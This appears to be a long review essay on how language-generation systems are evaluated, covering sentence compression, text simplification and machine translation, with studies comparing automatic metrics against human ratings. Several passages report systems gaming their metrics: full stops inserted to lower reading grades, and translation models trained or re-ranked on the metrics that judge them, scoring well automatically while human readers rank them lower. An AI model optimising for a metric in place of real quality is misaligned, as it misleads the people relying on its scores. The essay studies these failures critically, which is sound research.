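Noise in the training data, which Puzikov blames for the bad text, can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary model learned from the same references and still produced 146 grammatical outputs. The contrived model didn't simply copy bad references either. It received the references' words and produced 44 grammatical outputs, yet at least 63 of the 200 references are grammatical, and the one in the Provisur example has no faults.

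The supplied answers are a more likely cause, and faulty references may have made the problem worse, since the answers steer the model towards them. Reading the outputs of the version with the same memory but its own decisions could have tested this. That version had an F1 of 0.849, but Puzikov reports no analysis of its outputs. The supplied answers would be responsible for the fragments if these outputs were about as grammatical as the ordinary model's, while the memory itself would be responsible if they were as broken as the contrived model's.

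The verdicts also come from a single reader, Puzikov, the study's only author, who reports neither a second annotator nor any attempt to hide which system had written an output. Some of the printed verdicts are debatable. "This shutdown can be the final nail in our economic coffin" is listed as ungrammatical because it begins with "this", although it is a normal English sentence. "He first Postal Vote result can be announced before 10PM" counts as stitched, but the model only copied the source's misprint of "he" for "the". The standard for informativeness was also strict. The reference "Some parents in Bessemer City are complaining about a video" failed it, though many readers would accept that as a summary of a sentence about such a complaint.

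Disagreements of this kind could move the totals considerably without reversing the comparison. A sign test shows how much room there is. It leaves out the sentences on which both models got the same verdict and asks how often the others would split so unevenly if a change in either direction were equally likely. For grammar there are 128 such sentences, of which 13 improved:

p = 2 × [C(128, 0) + C(128, 1) + … + C(128, 13)] / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻²¹.

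For informativeness, 15 of the 93 changes were improvements (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹). The test rules out chance but not a biased reader. However, if a sceptic threw out 88 of the 115 cases in which grammar got worse and kept all 13 improvements, the result would still be significant at the 5% level (27 against 13, p ≈ 0.04). Many of the outputs, such as "Wynalda is mixing" and "POLICE a", are also clearly bad compressions.

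The contrived model wrote worse compressions of these 200 sentences, although its F1 on the whole development set was 0.041 higher. Puzikov does not give either model's F1 for the 200 alone, but in all three examples in the table above, the worse text has the higher score. This counterexample refutes the assumption that a higher F1 guarantees better compressions. It doesn't show that the published systems that gained F1 between 2015 and 2020 wrote worse text than their predecessors, and Puzikov says they could still have produced good compressions.

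### Would ratings have missed it?

Puzikov also claims that earlier human evaluations could not detect these problems. Nobody ran a rating study on the contrived model, so this is an inference from earlier studies not having reported them. The inference is not very convincing for the contrived model's own faults. Raters would be unlikely to give "Dickinson was a" a 4 for readability. With 156 of 200 outputs ungrammatical, the contrived model's average would almost certainly have been lower than the ordinary model's, and a conventional evaluation of these 200 sentences would have ranked the two correctly.

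The claim is stronger for the references and for the ordinary model's weak spots. Raters in earlier studies had no reason to ask why a good output had scored 0, because they saw neither the score nor the reference. The choice of sentences also mattered, because a random sample of 200 from the development set would contain only four or five of those Puzikov read, too few to affect an average much. Much of what the inspection added therefore came from choosing which outputs to read and what to compare them with. A crowd worker given the same 200 sentences, the references and a list of faults might have found many of the same problems.

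Some earlier researchers had noticed problems with the references, although Puzikov writes that none of the papers examined drew attention to the quality of the data. Two years before, *Deleter* (Niu, Xiong and Socher, 2019) had described a system that learns without references and deletes words step by step, guided by BERT's estimate of how natural the remaining text is. Its F1 on the Google dataset was 0.50, while the best trained systems had reached 0.85. The researchers suspected that references based on headlines were partly to blame, and in a footnote they quoted one that makes no sense: "mcdonalds is teaching to say to fast food". In the source, McDonald's is teaching its employees to say "no" to fast food. Niu and colleagues had evidently read some references closely, but they didn't count the bad ones. They used a different dataset, with compressions written by people, for their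 human evaluation.

### Later work on the dataset

Puzikov released the models' predictions and the error analysis, so another reader could check the verdicts sentence by sentence. The finding also appears in Puzikov's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Principled Approach to Natural Language Generation* (2021), but that is not independent confirmation. In the paper, Puzikov calls for further tests on other datasets and tasks.

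Researchers kept using the benchmark much as before. *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a model that, like the one in *Deleter*, learns without references. Its developers built their own small validation set and filtered it by hand for grammar and informativeness, leaving 280 pairs. They did not filter the Google test set this way, and reported an F1 of 0.71 on it.

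They also compared their model with a search procedure that optimised nearly the same automatic measures of fluency and similarity to the source. The search scored higher on those measures but lower on F1, at 0.64. They suggest that a mismatch between the two kinds of measure may be one reason. Reading the outputs side by side could have shown which system was better. Their short error analysis lists grammatical mistakes, changed meanings and wrongly split words, without counts.

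The most useful later evidence comes from *InstructCMP* (Do, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), which used large language models to compress sentences on instruction. A 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 5% of the Google training data got an F1 of 0.84. When the instruction also gave the length of the sentence and the number of words to keep, F1 rose to 0.87, and with 15% of the data it reached 0.89. The number of words to keep was the length of the reference. This is much milder help than the contrived model received, since a user may reasonably ask for a certain length, but the higher scores again depend partly on information about the reference.

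Do and colleagues also had crowd workers with university degrees rate 100 sentences from each of three datasets on five-point scales. Google's automatic references averaged 4.03 for grammar and 4.05 for informativeness. The human-written references in the other two datasets averaged 3.92 and 3.96 for grammar and 3.85 and 3.92 for informativeness. By these ratings, the automatic references are at least as good as the human-written ones. This is more surprising because the automatic references are much shorter, and raters tend to give short compressions lower scores.

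Either faulty references are uncommon outside the sentences that Puzikov selected, or raters are lenient about them. The averages don't show which explanation is right. The fine-tuned model scored 4.14 for grammar, higher than the references it was trained on, and Do and colleagues attribute this to how the dataset was built.

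## Text simplification: lost meaning behind good scores

Text simplification means rewriting a text so that it is easier to read but keeps its meaning. It can help language learners, children and people with conditions such as dyslexia. Simplification systems delete words, as compression systems do, but they also replace words, split or restructure sentences and sometimes add explanations. Deletion is still one of their main methods, and a detail that makes a text harder for one reader may be necessary for another.

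### The usual measures

Raters usually score each simplified sentence for fluency, preservation of meaning and simplicity. The common automatic metrics are BLEU, SARI and the Flesch-Kincaid grade level.

SARI compares the output with both the source and the reference. It sorts n-grams of up to four words into those that the system added, kept or deleted, and checks each group against the reference:

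SARI = (F1 for additions + F1 for kept n-grams + precision for deletions) / 3.

SARI's precision for deletions is the share of the deleted n-grams that the reference also omits. Some researchers report SARI on a scale from 0 to 1, and others use 0 to 100.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level uses neither the source nor the reference:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

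A lower Flesch-Kincaid grade means an easier text. In *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) trace the formula to a 1975 study that tested 531 Navy personnel on passages from training manuals. People had written those passages, so the formula rests on the assumption that the text is mostly free of errors.

### Improving the grade with full stops

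*An In-depth Evaluation of Large Language Models in Sentence Simplification* (Wu and Arase, 2024) discusses a 24-word sentence that shows how easily the Flesch-Kincaid grade can improve. The sentence comes from Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors rewrote for different reading levels. It begins "Sun said his fascination with the past started with his grandfather", and a second clause explains that the grandfather passed on old Beijing's accents, customs and opera. The sentence has 37 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 24 + 11.8 × 37/24 − 15.59, or about 12.0.

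Adding one full stop anywhere in the sentence halves the average sentence length and lowers the grade level to 7.3. "Sun said his fascination with the. Past started with his grandfather" lowers it as much as a sensible split does. Adding three full stops lowers it to 4.9.

Tanprasert and Kauchak inserted full stops at random places in the outputs of five simplification systems for Newsela and averaged the results over 100 runs. For Dress-Ls, a neural system, inserting a full stop in every output sentence lowered the grade from 5.0 to 1.4. BLEU fell from 0.237 to 0.195, and SARI only from 0.363 to 0.361. When they also replaced the longest word in each sentence with "the", the grade dropped to 0.2 and SARI was still 0.360. Dress-Ls already led on BLEU and SARI, and inserting full stops in only 10% of its sentences was enough to give it the best grade as well.

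SARI barely changed because deletions supplied some 90% of Dress-Ls's total, and a stray full stop has almost no effect on which parts of the source are missing. Averaged over the four n-gram lengths, Dress-Ls scored about 0.03 for additions, 0.07 for kept n-grams and 0.98 for deletions.

Tanprasert and Kauchak used no human raters, but most raters would notice a full stop after "the". They worry more about accidental gaming, since any system that frequently splits sentences will get better grades, even if it splits them badly.

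### How over-deletion can pass

Deleting a clause also improves the grade. Control-T5, an older model fine-tuned for simplification, cut the sentence about Sun to its first eleven words, for a grade of 6.9. GPT-4 began with "Sun's grandfather taught him about the culture of old Beijing" and kept the link to Sun's interest in the past, for a grade of 7.7. A compression that stitches two clauses together or stops abruptly looks wrong even without the source, but Control-T5's sentence is fluent, complete and simple. A rater who doesn't compare it closely with the source has no reason to suspect that half of the content is gone.

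Raters who do compare them can notice. Wu and Arase had annotators rate 10,471 outputs from four models against their sources, on scales from 1 to 3. Besides Control-T5 and GPT-4, the models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. These are the results on Newsela:

| | SARI | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Simplicity rating | Meaning rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.4 | 5.7 | 2.82 | 2.66 |
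| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.7 | 6.3 | 2.93 | 2.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.9 | 4.1 | 2.68 | 1.78 |
| Control-T5 | 38.6 | 4.2 | 2.97 | 1.16 |

Control-T5 has the best rating for simplicity and the worst for meaning, an average of 1.16. At least 84% of its meaning ratings must therefore have been 1, the mark for losing a lot of the original meaning. A conventional rating study was enough to expose this over-deletion because the raters could see the source and rated meaning separately. If they had judged only fluency and simplicity, Control-T5 would have looked excellent.

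The automatic metrics were less helpful. The two models with the easiest reading grades also lost the most meaning. Llama-3.2-3B has the highest SARI by a small margin, and Wu and Arase suspect that repetition inflated it. They had written 15 prompts, tested them on GPT-4 and kept those with the highest SARI. The prompt chosen for Newsela showed three alternative simplifications of each example sentence, and Llama sometimes copied this by writing several versions in a row. In one output, it wrote three times that a landowner called Gene Pfeifer wouldn't give up his land.

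The deletions come partly from the references. The annotators gave Newsela's references an average of only 1.67 for meaning. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) had already found the same problem by having three crowd workers grade the severity of each omission. In 43% of the Newsela references, the omission destroyed the main idea of the source sentence, and only 16% had no important omission. Some of the missing content was probably elsewhere in the simplified article, since the editors rewrote whole articles and could move information to a neighbouring sentence. But in the isolated sentence pairs that a system learns from, moved information looks the same as deleted information.

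Devaraj and colleagues also graded the outputs of several systems. On WikiLarge, a dataset of sentences from Wikipedia and its Simple English edition, a version of Dress and a fine-tuned T5 model had the same SARI score, 34.9, but severe omissions occurred in 26.2% of Dress's outputs and 3.2% of T5's. This doesn't prove that T5 simplified better, because a system that copies most of its input also omits little. But the two systems clearly had different faults that couldn't be seen from their SARI scores. The graders were crowd workers who had passed a test on ten example pairs, so a precise question and some screening were enough to reveal the difference.

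SARI can detect deletion under other conditions. Maddela and Alva-Manchego (2025), in *Adapting Sentence-Level Automatic Metrics for Document-Level Simplification Evaluation*, took 60 paragraphs that ChatGPT had simplified and removed the longest 20% of the sentences from each. SARI gave the shortened version a lower score in 88% of cases, more often than any other metric they tested. REFEREE, a metric fine-tuned on human ratings, did so in only 11%. It may have learned from raters that shorter is simpler, or it may perform poorly on paragraphs because it was designed for single sentences.

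SARI's success in this test is also limited to comparing two versions of the same text. When two systems write different texts, one can regain the score it loses for deletions by matching the reference's wording elsewhere.

### Marking every edit

In *Dancing Between Success and Failure*, Heineman, Dou and colleagues (2023) developed SALSA, a scheme in which annotators mark each edit a system made to the source. They record whether the edit adds, removes, alters or preserves information, assign it to one of 21 types covering both successes and failures, and rate how much it helps or harms on a three-point scale. Heineman and colleagues argue that counting only errors rewards cautious systems, since a system that changes little has few chances to make a mistake.

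Six trained undergraduates marked about 19,000 edits in 840 simplifications, mostly of long Wikipedia sentences chosen for their difficulty. Errors made up 16% of the models' edits, 9% of those by GPT-3.5 when its prompt included examples, and 6% of those by human writers. Of the outputs from GPT-3.5 and MUSS, a fine-tuned model, 63% contained at least one error, usually alongside several good edits.

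Some of these errors are easy to miss. When GPT-4 simplified a report that British grocery inflation had reached a record 17.1%, it wrote that the cost of groceries had "increased to a record 17.1%". The new sentence is fluent and uses simpler words, but it presents the inflation rate as a price.

Over-deletion was hard to judge even with this method. Bad deletions made up 35% of the errors in the human-written simplifications, compared with 8% of the errors in simplifications by GPT-3.5 with examples in its prompt. The annotators agreed well on where deletions occurred (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75), but in one case, where a writer had dropped the word "director" before the name Samuel Fuller, they disagreed about whether a reader would need it. Close reading can therefore reliably identify what is missing, but how much an omission matters depends on who the text is for.

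### Fewer types of error

Wu and Arase object that SALSA is too intricate, and that people without training in linguistics can't apply so many categories consistently. The agreement figures partly support them, with an alpha of only 0.12 for reordered words, 0.15 for substitutions that add information and 0.25 for changes of structure. However, these figures measure how well three annotators agreed on which words belonged to an edit, before a fourth settled the differences. Agreement was also much better for some common edits, such as sentence splits (0.66).

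Their own scheme defines seven types of error by their effect on the reader rather than by grammar. Seven advanced learners of English applied it to 4,500 outputs after a test and two and a half hours of training. They then discussed their labels until they agreed, in 20 sessions of about three hours each, which one of the researchers led. These discussions produced a single set of labels but didn't make the task less ambiguous. The final labels don't show how often the annotators disagreed at first, or whether another group would settle on the same answers.

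Wu and Arase give the counts for each type in *Fine-Grained Error Annotations for Sentence Simplification by Large Language Models* (2025). The table covers 900 outputs per model, from the three datasets on which they tested all four models.

| Error | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.2-3B | Control-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder words | 100 | 77 | 51 | 4 |
| Harder structure | 8 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
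| Meaning changed by wording | 74 | 55 | 110 | 176 |
| Meaning changed by structure | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| Important name replaced by a vague term | 14 | 2 | 35 | 104 |
| Repetition | 0 | 0 | 53 | 7 |
| Invented or unrelated information | 7 | 5 | 52 | 29 |
| Total | 211 | 173 | 326 | 350 |

Surprisingly, nearly half of GPT-4's errors made the vocabulary harder, although the task was to simplify the text. In one output, it replaced "only" with "sole" and "allowed" with "permitted". The ratings reflect this weakly at best. GPT-4 averaged 2.84 for simplicity across all the datasets, slightly below Qwen's 2.93 and Control-T5's 2.94, but these averages do not show whether vocabulary was the reason. Llama made about half as many of these errors but averaged even lower, at 2.82, so the ratings do not closely follow the error counts.

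Both methods favour GPT-4 and Qwen on meaning. But the simple ratings worked better than the error labels for over-deletion, because none of the seven error types covers a plain omission. Annotators could record some omissions under other types. For example, when Control-T5 shortened "the site for his library" to "a new library", they counted it as a change of meaning through wording. The lack of an omission type probably explains why Control-T5 has less than twice as many errors as GPT-4, although the raters judged that nearly all of its Newsela outputs had lost a lot of meaning. Annotators mainly find the faults on their list, and SALSA, though complex, does have a category for bad deletions.

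Two automatic metrics that score single sentences correlated too weakly with the presence of a labeled error to pick out faulty sentences. The correlation was −0.12 for BERTScore, which compares the word vectors of an output with those of a reference, and −0.16 for LENS, a model trained to predict human ratings. All these counts describe models that newer ones have since replaced (the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023), so they are better evidence about evaluation methods than about the errors current systems make.

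### Asking readers what they understood

Agrawal and Carpuat (2024), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, tested meaning more directly. They took 60 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, each with three multiple-choice questions, and prepared eleven versions of every paragraph: the original, a simplification by a human editor and the outputs of nine systems. They recruited 112 native English speakers online to read six paragraphs each. Agrawal and Carpuat also added a fifth option to the four answers for each question, that the text did not support any of them. A missing fact showed up when readers couldn't answer a question, so they didn't have to look for faults or compare the text with its source.

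Readers answered 78% of the questions correctly from the originals and 77% from the human simplifications. The figure was 76% for MUSS and 74% for both ChatGPT and a version of Control-T5. Each percentage is based on 180 answers and has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the test can't distinguish the best systems from one another or from the human editor.

The reading comprehension test clearly showed that one system, Keep It Simple, lost meaning. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to make its output simple, fluent and faithful, but people who read its texts answered only about 20% of the questions correctly and called 64% unanswerable. Its paragraphs averaged 74 words, compared with 137 for the originals. Agrawal and Carpuat also inspected its outputs by hand and found that it tended to delete content and invent facts.

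Although Keep It Simple did very badly, SARI scored it 33.1, above two decent systems (29.3 and 30.5) whose readers got about 70% of the questions right. Even so, SARI matched the overall ranking of the nine systems better than any other metric in the study, with a correlation of 0.73. BERTScore ranked Keep It Simple last. Ratings of how well the outputs preserved meaning might have done so too, but the study collected none.

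For the other eight systems, the evidence of over-deletion is limited. Readers marked 12% to 14% of the questions unanswerable even on texts written by people, often because the question required a difficult inference. Agrawal and Carpuat stress that the rate was at least 14% even for the best system, but simplification can account for only a few percentage points of that rate in most cases. The questions also cover only part of each paragraph, so a system could delete other facts without affecting its result.

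What a comprehension test measures matters as much as its questions. The earlier Keep It Simple study recorded how quickly people completed such a test, but Agrawal and Carpuat note that people read shorter passages faster regardless of how simple they were. A system that deletes too much would therefore score better on speed. Measuring accuracy penalises over-deletion, but native speakers' accuracy can't show whether a text has become easier, because they did equally well with the originals and the editors' simplifications. Showing that would require testing the language learners and other readers for whom the simplifications are meant.

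## Machine translation: professional translators against crowd workers

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition in which people judge the translations. For its 2020 news task, crowd workers scored the entries from Chinese to English, while a mix of researchers and translators scored those from English to German. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) then collected three new sets of judgements on leading entries: one from crowd workers using a scale, one from professional translators using the same scale, and one from professionals marking errors. Unlike the compression and simplification studies, this study can therefore separate the effect of who judges the translations from the effect of whether they rate them on a scale or mark errors.

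### The same translations, judged three ways

The test covered 1,418 segments translated into German and 2,000 translated into English, where a segment is one or more sentences. Each segment had ten translations, and people had written three of the German ones and two of the English ones. Crowd workers gave each segment one score from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Six professional translators per language pair used the same scale, and three of them scored each segment. Another six marked errors, with three of them checking each segment. All the raters were native speakers of the target language and could consult the source and the rest of the document.

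The error marking follows Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of EU research projects in the 2010s. It is a form of error annotation, with types such as mistranslation, omission and grammar and fixed levels of severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor one is noticeable but does not cost any meaning. Each mark then adds points, so a lower total is better:

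| Marked as | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (the whole segment is too garbled, or unrelated to the source) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark, such as a matter of taste | 0 |

Readers mark at most five errors in a segment, so its score lies between 0 and 25. Freitag and his co-authors tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. The weight therefore does not measure how much an error harms a reader.

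In an invented example, a German source reports that a council postponed a vote on a bridge because two members were ill, and a system writes "The council cancelled the vote on the bridge because two member were ill ." The word "cancelled" is a major mistranslation (5 points), which someone who reads only the English cannot notice. "Two member" is a minor grammatical error (1), and the space before the full stop is a minor punctuation error (0.1), so the total is 6.1. If a second reader agrees and a third considers "cancelled" only a minor error, for a total of 2.1, the segment's score is the average, (6.1 + 6.1 + 2.1) / 3, or about 4.8.

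### Expertise changed the rankings, error marking hardly did

The table shows how seven of the twenty translations ranked. The official Chinese-to-English ranking has nine places instead of ten because it leaves out one of the human translations.

| Translation | Official WMT | Crowd, scale | Professionals, scale | Professionals, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
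| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Human B, which came last in the official Chinese-to-English ranking, was seventh with crowd workers on the new scale and second with professionals by either method. The crowd workers were also more lenient and scored the translations closer together. Their averages for the ten English translations ranged from 4.83 to 5.11, while the professionals' ranged from 3.89 to 4.34. For German, the crowd workers' averages ranged from 4.85 to 5.31 and the professionals' from 3.32 to 5.16.

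The method the professionals used mattered much less. Ten translations make 45 pairs, and the two professional rankings reverse only one pair in German and none in English, although the scale produced one tie. A researcher who only needs to know which system is better could therefore have professionals use a simple scale. Freitag and colleagues think this is sufficient for a competition like WMT.

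They argue that error marking separates close competitors better than the scale does, but their example, Tencent and DiDi in Chinese to English, offers little support for this. The two systems' published averages differ by 0.04 on the scale and 0.29 in error points, but the two methods use different units. As a share of the gap between the best and worst machine systems, the difference is 29% on the scale and 35% in error points.

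Error marking has a clearer advantage in showing why translations differ, which a ranking cannot do. In German, the machine systems lost 4.3 times as many points for mistranslations as two of the human translators did. The humans, however, lost more points for adding content that was not in the source, and in English they also lost more for omissions. Freitag and his co-authors suggest that human translators sometimes sacrifice accuracy for fluency.

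Linguists wrote Human P by paraphrasing an existing German translation as much as possible. It ranked tenth in the official ranking but third with the professionals. The researchers think crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to check. If they are right, a system could score higher with such raters by translating word for word. But the official German raters were researchers and translators, and the crowd workers on the new scale ranked Human P fifth, closer to the professionals' third place.

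In German, the crowd's ranking agreed with that of the error-marking professionals on 41 of the 45 pairs, while the official ranking agreed with it on only 29. Other weaknesses in the official evaluation may explain this. It kept fewer than one rating for every two German segments, and it rated different documents for different systems. In Chinese to English, where the crowd agreed with the professionals on 27 pairs, the official raters compared each output with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese source, which puts a good translation with different wording at a disadvantage.

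The study shows that professionals can reverse a ranking, but not that crowd workers always rank systems wrongly. Each segment also received three ratings from professionals and only one from the crowd, which makes the professionals' averages steadier. No crowd workers marked errors, so it is unknown whether doing so would have helped untrained readers notice more.

### Metrics that agreed with the professionals

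Freitag and colleagues also compared automatic metrics with the professionals' error scores. On average, a metric ranked about 82% of pairs of machine systems in the same order as the professionals did for German, and 72% for English. The official human scores matched the professionals' order for 67% and 64% of pairs. Metrics that use word vectors from pretrained language models tended to do better than those that only compare surface text, though not consistently.

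The metrics did much worse when the comparison included human translations. Agreement dropped to about 56% in German and 58% in English, compared with 50% for guessing. The metrics could rank the machine systems of 2020 better than the official raters did, but they mostly failed to rank the human translations above those systems, even though the human translations were better than all of them. A metric that works on one kind of translation may not work on another, including translations that a system has selected for scoring well on that metric.

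### Choosing a translation with the metric that will judge it

A neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible output and normally returns one close to the most probable. The result can be too literal. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence that said an outbreak had come "mit Ansage". The system translated the phrase as "with announcement", while human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue".

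Instead of relying on probability, a developer can have the system produce many candidates and choose among them with a metric. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, each candidate takes a turn as a stand-in reference for the others. With N candidates y₁ to y_N and a metric u, the system returns the candidate h with the highest average score:

average score of h = [u(h, y₁) + u(h, y₂) + … + u(h, y_N)] / N.

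A related method, quality estimation, scores each candidate against the source without a reference. Both methods favor translations that the metric scores highly, including good ones and ones with faults the metric misses. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one of them has such a fault and a high score.

Freitag, Grangier and their co-authors generated 1,000 candidates for each sentence and had professional translators mark errors in the chosen outputs. They tried several metrics. YiSi compares word vectors, and BLEURT is a neural model that learned from earlier human ratings. These are the English-to-German results for the usual method, for selection with each of these two metrics (BLEURT in its newer version), and for a human translation:

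| Translation | YiSi score | BLEURT score | Error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable output | 85.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| Selected with YiSi | 86.0 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| Selected with BLEURT | 83.1 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 84.7 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Selecting with YiSi raised the YiSi score but also raised the error points by a fifth, so anyone who compared the two outputs on YiSi would have chosen the worse one. Selecting with BLEURT did improve the translations, removing nearly a fifth of the error points, a statistically significant reduction. But BLEURT greatly exaggerated the improvement, scoring the selected output above the human translation, which had less than a quarter as many error points.

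The differences were smaller from German to English. The human translation had the most error points, at 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the most probable output and 0.27 for the one selected with BLEURT. Professionals who mark errors therefore don't automatically favour human translations.

### WMT25: an automatic ranking and its correction

By 2025 many competitors were using metrics in this way, and most were building on large language models. Of the 36 teams at WMT25, eleven reported minimum Bayes risk decoding and nine mentioned quality estimation separately. The organisers first published an automatic ranking, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), so that teams could write up their systems. They warned that it might be biased toward systems that re-rank candidates by either method, and noted that developers could also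 optimise a model for the same metrics during training.

To reduce the problem, the organisers for most languages combined scores from two language models prompted to judge translations and three metrics trained on human ratings. The combined score, AutoRank, gives the best system a 1. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledged that combining measures offers limited protection, because trained metrics tend to agree with one another and some teams had used the same judging method to train their systems.

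The official ranking relied on human readers. For most languages they used error span annotation, in which a reader marks each error as major or minor, without naming its type, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports both rankings. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with seven billion parameters, led AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs with a human evaluation, but human readers placed it in the leading group in only three of those 15. The table shows five pairs in which its AutoRank was 1.0. A range of places means the differences were not statistically significant.

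| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Its place | Best machine system, human score | That system's AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | 6.7 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77.6 | 1.8 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | 2.5 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 | 4.4 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 1–4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.4 | 4.4 |

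The organisers think the model's training may explain the difference. Its developers had used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a larger version of one of the AutoRank metrics and from a language model that judged translations by the same method as AutoRank's two judges. AutoRank had overrated the model by making it look like the best system overall, but it was still good for its size. Among systems with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, it was the best in ten language pairs.

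The score of 3.2 in Egyptian Arabic probably has a simpler cause. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety the task required, and that metrics which ignore the target language would probably miss this. Any Egyptian reader would notice at once, so a plain rating would have exposed the fault, as long as the rater knew which variety to expect.

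The warning about re-ranking was only partly right. Laniqo, which used both re-ranking methods, was ahead of Claude 4 on AutoRank in Italian (7.6 against 8.4, where lower is better), but readers scored it 53.4 and Claude 4 72.1. Algharb also used both methods, yet it won English to Chinese outright despite an AutoRank of 4.2. Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose lead shrank the most often, used metrics as a training signal and did not report re-ranking. All three systems were optimised for a metric, whether in training or re-ranking, and this may or may not improve the translation.

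AutoRank also determined which systems received human evaluation. The organisers took the eight highest-ranked small open systems, then added the highest-ranked of the rest until they had about 18 per language pair. For English to Japanese, 25 systems got no human evaluation, and their AutoRank position became their official result.

Human translations came first less consistently than in the 2020 data. They were in the leading group in six of the 15 language pairs that included a human translation, and in English to Chinese ten machine systems ranked above the human translator. The organisers point out that professional translations can contain errors and that readers may have their own preferences.

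### Checking the readers

Some of the WMT25 readers were linguists, researchers or students rather than professional translators. For several languages, including Serbian, the readers were bilingual speakers whom the data company Toloka had selected for good work on its platform. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation later examined the Serbian readers' marks.

Some of the marks were unreliable. Error marking can be as arbitrary as rating, even though it looks more objective. Readers left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. Several systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of the Cyrillic that the task required. In a number of those segments, readers marked every word as an error without looking for real mistakes, and gave scores ranging from 10 to 90.

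The researcher then re-evaluated nine translations of each of 40 documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still clearly ahead of the others, including the human translation. Claude 4 and one commercial service did notably worse than in the official evaluation. Only one reader judged this small selection, so the results are better evidence that the official marks had problems than that the new ranking is correct.

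During this work the researcher also started to mark unusually good passages, meaning those that departed from the source's wording, kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Error marking alone would not distinguish these from flat but correct sentences. GemTrans, which was only in the middle of the official ranking, had the most. Such passages made up 5.7% of its words, compared with about 4.2% in the human translation, but errors made up 9.6%.

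That limitation matters most for literature. Literary texts received the highest scores at WMT25, which surprised Kocmi and colleagues. One reason may be that they picked especially difficult texts for news, speech and social media but had too few stories to do the same for literature. They also suggest that readers who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that is technically correct but loses the author's voice or the pleasure of reading. To find that out, evaluators would have to ask people how they experienced the story.

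### Comparing several translations at once

When readers judge translations separately, a strict reader can put one system at a disadvantage. Freitag and colleagues found that comparisons are more accurate when the same people read every system's translations of the same sentences. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) applies this to error span annotation by having readers evaluate several translations at once. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page likewise describes the conference's main evaluation as "contrastive" and "dynamic".

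A simpler option is to ask readers which of two translations is better. *FiRE* (2026) does this separately for each of several criteria, and suggests that its readers agreed well because choosing between two translations is easier than giving each an absolute score. The number of comparisons grows quickly, though, since six systems make 15 pairs for every source sentence.

The WMT26 data provide a recent test of what happens when metrics select translations. Ten language pairs had no human reference translations, so Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built substitute references for these pairs and six others. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced up to 26 candidate translations for each of 3,277 documents, and a program selected one per document using metrics that need no reference.

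In the first version, a language identifier flagged 154 of the selected documents as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms in Indonesian. Most of the others were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The problem affected 54 of the 198 Kazakh documents. Some of these texts had the best metric scores of any candidate. The researchers added a penalty for the wrong language, which removed all the flagged cases, and entered the new selection in the competition.

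Human error marking then revealed a fault the language check could not. The program's output scored within about two points of the six strongest systems on the 100-point scale when it chose a candidate from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points below them when it chose one from a smaller open model. Gemini's own entry scored almost the same on both groups of segments (82.8 and 82.5), so the second group was not harder to translate. In that group, the metric had ranked the smaller model's text above candidates from far stronger models. Kanojia and colleagues conclude that the selection objective was at fault.

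The same data show that scoring translations against references can favour a system that helped write them. GPT-5.5 had supplied 23% of the substitute references, and it came first when the researchers scored all the competing systems by their overlap with those references, but human readers ranked it eighth.

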